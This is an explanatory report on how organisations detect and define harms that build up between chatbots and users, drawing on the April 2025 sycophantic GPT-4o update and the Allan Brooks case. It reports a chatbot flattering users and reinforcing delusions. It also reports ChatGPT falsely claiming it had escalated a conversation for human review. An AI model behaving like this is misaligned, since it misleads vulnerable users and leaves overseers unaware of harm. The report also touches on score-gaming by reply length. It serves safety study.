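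Outcome evidence is more urgent for emotional reliance, because a badly placed threshold would include many contented people. One survey that Diel and colleagues cite classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. Many such questionnaires take their questions from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and some count practical reliance together with emotional attachment. No one has checked them against a clinician's assessment, so a high score could mean that a person is in trouble or that they use a chatbot every day and like it.

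## Spotting a new pattern after release

A criterion finds only the kind of harm its author had in mind. To find one that nobody has described yet, an organisation could have people read random conversations and note whatever worries them. This takes a lot of reading when the harm is rare. If a pattern occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

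If a pattern occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two minutes per conversation, that would take 1,000 hours.

A reader who sees only one strange conversation may think it is a one-off. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three like it, the organisation needs to read about 63,000 conversations, or about 126,000 if its readers recognise only half of the cases.

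Reading the longest conversations first can shorten the search. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a case, and the longest 1% of conversations contain half of the cases. Then one in 200 of those long conversations is a case, and reading about 600 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But this search would miss a harm that builds up over many short chats.

In the spring of 2025, the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT came from testers, users and reporters rather than from a review of this kind.

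### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

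The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and others involved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

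OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

- Its offline tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares results, people seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.
- Staff who talked with the model at length gave their impressions, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

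No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies the user, but had not yet made this research part of the process. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but users in the A/B test approved of it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account. Their newspaper, The New York Times, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The accounts disagree about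 whether staff had identified the problem as sycophancy, but in both, people who talked with the model noticed something that the measurements had missed.

The A/B test had shown a change in users' behaviour, but OpenAI saw it as good news. Four employees told the Times that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. By then the company was using the rate at which users returned as an important measure of success.

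Users caught the flattery within two days because it was sudden and anyone could see it in a single reply. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Users who could laugh at such a reply were in little danger from it. They would have joked far less about a slower change, or one that affected only people in a fragile state.

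The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing each version with the one before is a good way to detect a sudden change, but it can't detect a fault that both versions share.

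### Allan Brooks and his attempt to report the problem

In May, the March version was again ChatGPT's default. That month, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He had no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over 21 days, more than 14 hours a day.

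With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. ChatGPT also urged him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped him break free of these beliefs, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

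Adler then ran the transcripts through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed and open-sourced earlier that year as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI could have detected the excessive validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

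This result doesn't prove that the classifiers would have found Brooks in time. Adler ran them on a conversation that he knew had gone wrong, and the reported figures include no comparison with people who were fine. If one user in a thousand had scores as high, a service with 500 million weekly users would have 500,000 accounts to review. A rule that also required many hours of use a day would shorten the list considerably and still include Brooks.

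When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the case. A few hours later, it said it had submitted several critical flags and the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true. ChatGPT can't start a human review or check whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Its claims were so emphatic that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature. A user who believed ChatGPT might not have contacted OpenAI directly, in which case the company would never have received the report.

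Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological effects and offering his transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next reply was about chatbots' factual errors and suggested that he give bad responses a thumbs down. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again OpenAI didn't engage with the details. Adler found no sign that the reports had reached anyone who could act on them.

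Support staff deal mostly with questions about settings, payments and wrong answers, and they probably treated Brooks's message as the most similar problem they knew. The automated judge that Zhang and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when it classified faulty coffee orders as tone-of-voice problems. A support form therefore needs a category for harms that fit nowhere else, and someone has to read the reports filed under it.

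An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

### Why organisations notice late

Interaction harms take time to build up. Bond (2026) reports in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* that Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who had been using ChatGPT to outline scripts, spent two months in a delusional spiral that began in spring 2025. In the year before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had released a major GPT-4o update every two to three months. A spiral as long as Small's can start under one version and cause harm under the next, which makes it hard to tell which version caused it. A two-week A/B test would end long before the harm occurred.

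The injury also tends to happen away from the chat. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that Small went to a beach one April evening for a date with a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. A chat log might contain the plans for the evening, but OpenAI could learn that nobody came only if she typed it in afterward.

Satisfaction scores do not help identify a harm while the user still believes the chatbot, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study showed. User ratings did not alert OpenAI to the problem with GPT-4o, and the company contributed to it by training the model on them.

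People outside the company usually can't search its chat records for a new pattern. Adler could study the Brooks case only because Brooks shared his transcripts. Staff inside the company are bound by privacy rules. Some business customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their data, and users delete their chats, so some of the evidence may be gone by the time anyone knows what to look for.

What an organisation searches for depends on the harms it already knows about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material in early 2025, but the company wasn't yet searching for signs of distress. OpenAI later wrote that it sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects that a user is planning to harm others. That criterion wouldn't have covered Brooks, who wasn't planning to harm anyone. Even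 for known harms, there may be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Newer tools have the same restriction. OpenAI's safety context addresses slow build-up by drawing on earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that this safeguard improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company had named both dangers in advance.

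OpenAI knew enough to write at least a rough criterion much earlier. In 2020, its staff argued over Replika, which used OpenAI's technology and whose users were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released an update without testing for it. Nobody at OpenAI had foreseen every detail of what happened to Brooks, but they didn't need to in order to test for flattery.

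### Where the first sign can come from

| Source | Speed | Coverage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Days to months | People who realise that something is wrong and find somewhere to report it | Misses those who still believe the chatbot |
| Clinicians | Months | People ill enough to need care | Severe cases, and patients who mention the chatbot |
| Journalists and support groups | Weeks to months | People willing to tell their story | Dramatic cases and famous products |
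| Incident databases | After the press | Events that reporters have covered | The same as the press, with few gradual harms |
| Clustering of conversations | Days, once staff run it | A large sample of one company's conversations | Common patterns, and only what users type |
| Usage anomalies | Days | Every account | Heavy users, including contented ones |

User messages were among the earliest signs in 2025. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" while using ChatGPT. That same month, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people delighted with a chatbot that they felt understood them as no person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. A company that searches only complaints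 for new harms would miss messages like these, so it should also read a sample of the positive messages it receives.

Clinicians are the only people on the list who can examine a patient, talk to the family and rule out other causes. But each of them sees few such patients, and connecting cases in different hospitals takes time. An early review by Morrin and fellow psychiatrists used 17 cases taken from news articles published between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

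Reporters can find people whom no hospital or company has on record. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But reporters mostly learn of cases from people who contact them, and ChatGPT repeatedly told users caught up in conspiracy theories or distress to email Kashmir Hill, one of the reporters, calling her "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. She would therefore hear from many ChatGPT users even if other chatbots did as much damage.

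Incident databases collect reports of harm so that people can compare events that happened far apart. The largest, the AI Incident Database, gathered more than 1,200 incidents between November 2020 and October 2025, including 279 added in 2025. Hoffmann (2025) used it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to study how AI causes harm, and warns that it contains too many attention-grabbing events because it depends on journalism. The database also works poorly for harms that are not single events. One of Hoffmann's examples is the effect of AI companions on human relationships, which has no date to enter and often no obvious victim.

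These sources can look more independent than they are. If a newspaper describes a man's breakdown, a psychiatrist includes him in a review, and a volunteer adds him to a database, all three sources are reporting the same case. An organisation should trace each report back to the person it describes before counting how many sources agree.

All of them also collect reports of harm but not of help. A comment quoted in the forum post *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* cites a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. Few people would think to report that to a regulator. The omission doesn't matter much for spotting a new harm, but it does matter for judging from the same reports whether the product does more harm than good.

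Usage data don't depend on anyone reporting a problem. A sudden rise in all-night sessions, or in users who paste the same long text into every new chat, may justify reviewing a sample of those accounts. The cause may be harmless, such as a deadline, an account that several people share or a program that sends messages automatically. Usage data will also miss someone who sends a partner one disastrous message written by a chatbot, because that person's usage looks like anyone else's.

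### Grouping conversations by what they have in common

Clustering lets an organisation search a large number of conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in four main steps:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
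2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups the conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that staff can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, far less than paying people to read them.

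Clio can find patterns that no single conversation contains. In one run, it grouped together a large number of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections, because it didn't expect to think of every risk beforehand.

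The tool can also expose gaps in existing criteria. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the team examined the groups where they differed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An organisation could look for interaction harms in the same way, by asking a model a broad question about each conversation and reading the groups that the model rates as concerning but no criterion covers. The search would still miss anything the model doesn't rate as concerning.

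Rare patterns are harder to find this way. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A pattern in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a run of 100,000, so Clio would drop it with that minimum. A run of 500,000 would contain about 50 cases and cost roughly $244 at the same rate. Even if the software put every case in the same group, that group would fall below the minimum about half the time.

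When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it removes the minimum group size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This helps it find small groups, but also removes part of the protection that makes large-scale searches acceptable to users. Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio isn't useful for rare patterns and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Its main accuracy figure, 94%, comes from sorting 19,476 synthetic conversations into known categories, which is easier than recognising a category nobody has thought of.

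For interaction harms, the question used in the first step matters a lot. If the question is what task the user wanted done, the machinist's conversations will end up in separate groups for chemistry, product design, marriage and resignation letters, each among thousands of harmless ones. It would be better to summarise a whole month of a user's conversations and ask what the user had changed in their life because of the chatbot. Someone who had given up sleep, a job and his savings might then be grouped with others like him. But this requires the organisation to link each user's conversations, which reduces users' privacy.

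### Comparing complaints about one model with the rest

Drug regulators have a method for finding new side effects in voluntary reports. They don't know how many cases go unreported, so they can't calculate a risk from the reports alone. They can still check whether a symptom makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The measure is called the proportional reporting ratio, and an organisation can calculate it for chatbots:

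ratio = share of complaints about one model that mention the problem / share of complaints about other models that mention it.

Here is an invented example in which the problem is losing touch with reality.

| | Complaints that mention it | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Other models | 15 | 3,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3% / 0.5% = 6. With so few complaints the figure is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 12.7), but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In drug safety, a ratio of 2 or more from at least three reports is often enough to justify a closer look.

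A ratio of 6 doesn't mean the model is six times as dangerous. Nobody has checked the complaints, and two of them could come from the same family. The model may also attract people who were already unwell, perhaps because of its reputation for warmth. The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the developer fixed a billing fault that had caused 200 of the 400 complaints, the model's share would double to 6% and the ratio would rise to 12, although no more people had come to harm.

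Publicity can create the whole signal. Suppose that 2 of the first 390 complaints about the model mention losing touch with reality, about the same share as for other models. Then a newspaper describes a man who broke down while using it. Ten readers who would otherwise have said nothing recognise their own experience and complain. Now 12 of 400 complaints mention losing touch with reality, as in the table.

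Press coverage can also hide a real difference. If the press covers chatbots in general and 75 more users of other models write in about the problem, the figure for those models becomes 90 of 3,075, or 2.9%. The ratio falls to about 1, even if the first model does more harm.

The organisation can allow for some of this by recording when each complaint arrived and when the harm began, then recalculating the ratio using only complaints that arrived before the first news story. It should also look for the pattern in data that don't depend on people writing in. Suppose the pattern occurs in 1 in 200 of the longest conversations with the suspect model, and one-sixth as often with another model. Reviewers would need to read about 2,600 long conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for comparing two risks. Only a company that holds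 the logs of both models can do this, so a company will usually have to compare the suspect model with its own earlier versions, which may have the same fault, as the March version of GPT-4o did.

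## Changing the criteria

When reviewers find a harm that no criterion covers, the organisation has to decide whether to change its criteria. The second version of the emotional reliance criterion, for example, counts people only if they say the chatbot has replaced things like sleep, work or other people, or they couldn't cope without it. It misses a user who messages the chatbot every hour from midnight to six and never mentions being tired. It also wrongly counts the woman who has stopped answering an ex-partner who threatens her. Correcting both faults would improve the criterion, but next month's count would no longer measure the same thing as last month's.

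### Why nobody can settle the criteria in advance

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that an organisation can avoid this by thinking harder before it starts to count. The researchers asked nine people who build products with language models to judge the output of a model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggested criteria that they could edit. They then graded outputs as good or bad, while the software wrote several automatic checks for each criterion and kept the ones that best matched their grades.

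Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require it only for most entities. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this useful, but it didn't end the drift, because people kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

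People can also agree on the wording of a criterion but interpret it differently, and they may not notice until they apply it to a specific case. Participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted the model to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. Consistent grades can be misleading too. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

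The study was small and the stakes were low. It can't show how quickly standards would change for someone who reads conversations about suicide, or whether the changed standards are better. The two people who went from "all" to "most" may have learned that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. Similarly, a rater who has read 500 flattering replies could stop noticing flattery.

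Later work on chatbot harms is consistent with this finding. Moore and colleagues had to keep rewriting their codes as they compared labels. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues showed that discussion beforehand doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

An organisation can detect drift by giving raters old conversations again, mixed in with new ones. Suppose raters flagged 60 of 200 conversations in March and 78 of the same 200 in September. The conversations haven't changed, so the 30% increase comes from the raters. If reported prevalence also rose by 30% over that period, the organisation has no good evidence that more users are in trouble.

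### A procedure for revision

Since standards will change anyway, an organisation should change its criteria deliberately and on known dates. It has six decisions to make.

1. When to review. Set a date at least once a year. Review sooner if raters keep disagreeing about the same kind of conversation, if several unrelated cases worry reviewers but fit no criterion, or if the product gains a feature such as memory.
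2. Whether a new criterion is provisional. A provisional criterion is enough when real cases exist but raters can't yet agree on them. Count the cases, but don't train a model on the criterion or let it block a release, and set a date to confirm or drop it. If the possible injury is death, act on clinical judgement in the meantime.
3. What kind of change to make. Choose the smallest one that fixes the fault.
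4. Who signs off. The people who read the conversations should propose the wording and clinicians should check it. The person who approves it should not be someone whose targets depend on the resulting number.
5. What to rescore. Apply the old and new criteria to the same random sample of conversations, including ones that the old criterion passed.
6. How to record the change. Keep both wordings, the date, the reason, the cases that prompted the change and the size of the jump in the count.

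OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets new AI laws in California and the EU, and includes rules for its own revision. OpenAI assesses the document at least every 12 months. Senior staff or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to a board committee for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The deadline and the published reasons are worth copying, but for criteria about conversations, the people who read the conversations should also be able to propose changes.

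OpenAI's documents also contain examples of every kind of change, including several from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Change | When it fits | Example from OpenAI | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Cases fit no criterion | Emotional reliance, October 2025 | A new series with no past |
| Split | One label covers cases that need different responses | "Model autonomy" became three categories, April 2025 | Nobody can divide the old total without rereading the cases |
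| Merge | Two labels overlap heavily | Hate and harassment, July 2026 | The old counts don't add up to the new one |
| Reword | Raters or readers misunderstand the label | "Violence" became "gore", July 2026 | None if only the name changes |
| Retire | Every recent model passes | Two tests of prompt injection, September 2026 | The series ends |

When two categories are merged, their old counts can't simply be added if one message can carry both labels. If raters flagged 30 messages for harassment and 20 for hate, and 10 of these were flagged for both, the merged count is 40. Renaming a category is harmless only if readers know about the change. OpenAI stated that its "gore" test was the same as the earlier violence test, so readers can tell why the violence score no longer appears.

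Retiring a test carries a different risk, that a later decline will go unnoticed. One of the retired tests measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. OpenAI's models improved on it from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5, so it could no longer show improvement. It could still show a decline, and OpenAI's models have got worse before, as when GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Rerunning an old test takes little effort, so a developer can stop publishing the score but keep checking it.

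For the emotional reliance criterion, rewording is enough. An invented entry in the change log might read:

> Version 3, which took effect on 1 March, counts lost sleep that the messages show, even if the user never mentions it. It does not count lost contact with someone who threatened or hurt the user. The criteria changed because raters found that version 2 had missed 11 users who were up all night and wrongly counted 4 people. In the first week, version 2 flagged 0.10% of users and version 3 flagged 0.16%.

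### The five tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

An organisation can also set conditions that a risk must meet before anyone tracks it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (updated April 15, 2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a capability under it only if the risk passes five tests. Most of these tests are hard to meet for a harm that builds up slowly between a person and a chatbot.

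| Test | What it requires | A slowly accumulating interaction harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from the AI to severe harm | Probably passes |
| Measurable | Tests of a capability that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | A believable way to reach the scale above | Depends on whether separate injuries count together |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguable |
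| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Fails, unless it ends in something like a death |

The severity test is easier to meet than it looks. In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them came to grave harm, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet the test if OpenAI adds up injuries to different people in different months. The framework's definition leaves open whether injuries can be counted this way. The newer governance framework leaves less room for this, since its numerical thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, apply to a single incident.

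Novelty is harder to judge. People formed delusions with the help of books, sects and internet forums long before 2021, and some users had already fallen in love with Replika. But none of those offered hundreds of millions of people an agreeable partner at any hour. The harm could therefore count as new under the words "at that scale".

The clearest failure is on the last test, which concerns the outcome rather than how long it takes to arrive. A suicide after two months of conversation could therefore meet it. Lost friendships, fading skills and a habit of letting the chatbot decide would not, because people don't feel these harms at a single moment and many of them can be reversed. A developer can also restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update.

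Measurability is the most awkward requirement, because it can keep a harm from ever qualifying. If nobody tracks a risk because there is no good test for it, fewer people have a reason to build one. Sycophancy is also a tendency rather than a capability, so a model can become more sycophantic without becoming more capable. OpenAI tried to avoid the measurement problem by creating Research Categories, a provisional tier for risks that don't yet meet all five requirements. For these risks, it promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop ways to measure it and publish summaries where feasible. The April revision moved nuclear and radiological risks into this tier.

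OpenAI had tracked persuasion until then, but it put persuasion in neither group. It wrote that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle these risks through its usage rules, its misuse investigations and the Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. It also said it would keep studying how models affect emotional well-being.

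There is a good case for this decision. The framework can require OpenAI to halt a model's development, and a company that applied such a rule to every worrying behaviour would soon stop taking it seriously. But persuasion was the tracked category closest to interaction harm, and leaving it out of the Research Categories meant the framework no longer committed OpenAI to developing a test for it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update began nine days later. A persuasion test might not have detected the problem, because it measures how well a model changes people's minds, and this model mostly affirmed what people already believed.

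The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to develop the framework further, but the plans concerned monitoring, alignment and security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's threshold for cyberattacks. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered the same three tracked categories as the April 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

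The governance framework partly restores persuasion as a risk by covering "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no levels for it, though each of the other risks in the document has three. It argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. The definition refers to strategic distortion of behaviour, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that, without any plan, agrees with a machinist about his battery for seven weeks.

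### What OpenAI added to its standard tests

On October 27, 2025, six months after removing persuasion from the framework, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. The process for adding these two interaction harms was much simpler than the framework's. OpenAI had real conversations, definitions reviewed by outside clinicians, and enough difficult cases to build a test. It did not have to show that thousands of people would die or that the harm was impossible in 2021.

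A lower bar for adding a harm to the new tests makes sense because the consequences are smaller. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced no pass mark for the new tests, so a poor score is a warning, and the company decides how to respond. This seems a reasonable starting point for a harm that most people recover from. But in April of that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though a few testers had warned about it.

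OpenAI kept the added criteria. Diplo's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company scored its next models on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. By September 2026, OpenAI had stricter thresholds on emotional reliance for users under 18, in effect splitting the criterion by age. Its MentalHealthBench covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Transluce includes some exploratory behaviours in its own tests, which work much like provisional criteria.

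In the same announcement, OpenAI described changes to the Model Spec. Under the changes, the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. It should also respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI said the changes made longstanding goals more explicit.

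Even clarifying a criterion can change how many responses fail, although the responses themselves stay the same. For example, a rater working from the old text might have passed the polite excuse the chatbot wrote for the student who wanted to miss her sister's birthday, while a rater who had just read that the model should support real-world relationships might fail it.

### Keeping the counts comparable

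Suppose the organisation applies versions 2 and 3 of its emotional reliance criterion to the same million users in the first week of March.

| | Version 3 flags | Version 3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 flags | 900 | 100 |
| Version 2 passes | 700 | 998,300 |

Version 2 flags 1,000 users (0.10%) and version 3 flags 1,600 (0.16%), so the new criterion flags 1.6 times as many. A month later the organisation uses only version 3, which flags 0.14%. To convert this to the old scale, divide by the ratio:

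0.14% / 1.6 = 0.0875%, or about 0.088%.

The published figure has risen from 0.10% to 0.14%, but the problem has shrunk by an eighth.

This conversion assumes that version 3 would still flag 1.6 times as many users as version 2, which holds only if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose the app introduced a bedtime reminder in March, and the number of users flagged only by version 3 fell from 700 to 300, while the number flagged by both versions rose from 900 to 1,100. Version 3's total would fall from 1,600 to 1,400 users, or 0.14%. But if another 100 users met only version 2, that version would flag 1,200, or 0.12%, so the problem would have grown by a fifth on the old scale. The organisation can detect such a change by running version 2 on a random sample for a few more months.

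The sample has to be large. With a million users each time, a fall from 1,600 flags to 1,400 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100,000 users, the fall would be from 160 to 140, which is compatible with a true change anywhere from a 30% fall to a 10% rise.

The ratio also converts the number of flags, not the number of true cases. If 80% of version 2's 1,000 flags are correct but only 60% of version 3's 1,600 are, the two versions find 800 and 960 true cases. Version 3 then finds only 20% more true cases, although it raises 60% more flags.

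An organisation can rescore old conversations with the new criterion instead of converting new figures to the old scale, but it needs a random sample of those conversations. If it kept only conversations from the 1,000 users that version 2 had flagged, version 3 would flag 900 of them and seem narrower, because the 700 users whom only version 3 flags would be missing. Users also delete their chats, so the sample may become less representative with age.

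Developers can rescore old models too. When OpenAI introduced its tests for emotional reliance and mental health, it ran them on both the August and October versions of GPT-5, which put their scores on the same scale. It marked the August scores as retrospective.

Another method keeps the conversations and the criterion fixed and changes only the model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite those replies, so that any fault in the simulation would affect both models. It forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare categories, so the forecast is encouraging but not precise. Because the new model writes only one reply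 per conversation, the method can't show whether it would have started a spiral itself.

Whichever method it uses, an organisation should avoid changing the criterion, the automated judge and the model in the same week. If the count then jumps, nobody can tell which change caused it.

### How revision goes wrong

Definitions of harm tend to widen because there is always a sad case that they just exclude. In an invented example, the number of users in serious trouble stays at 200 while each new version of the criterion adds milder cases.

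| Criterion counts | Users flagged | Share in serious trouble |
|---|---|---|
| People who have lost sleep, work or friends | 1,600 | 12.5% |
| Also people who sometimes prefer the chatbot to a friend | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| Also people who seek comfort from it every day | 60,000 | 0.3% |

After all the additions, a reviewer would read about 300 accounts to find one person who needs help, even though each addition might look reasonable to the people who propose it. To prevent this, the organisation can keep part of the definition fixed. Emotional reliance means attachment at the expense of something, so a user who has lost nothing belongs under another criterion or none. Publishing the number of severe cases separately also helps, because that number would have stayed at 200 here despite the additions.

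Standards can also loosen, especially if raters compare each chatbot with the others they see. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guards against this by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, so the comparison doesn't shift as everyone gets used to better models. Raters of conversations could likewise compare new replies with a fixed set of examples.

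Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to satisfy the criterion without improving. On HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test, a model can gain points just by writing longer replies, because they have more chances to include something on the rubric. In its published scores, OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies.

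| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the best raw score of the three but the worst adjusted score. The adjustment is sensible, but developers could now raise their scores by making replies too short. A criterion for emotional reliance that rewards any mention of friends would have a similar weakness. A chatbot could meet it by ending every message with a suggestion to take a walk with a friend, while still encouraging the user to keep chatting.

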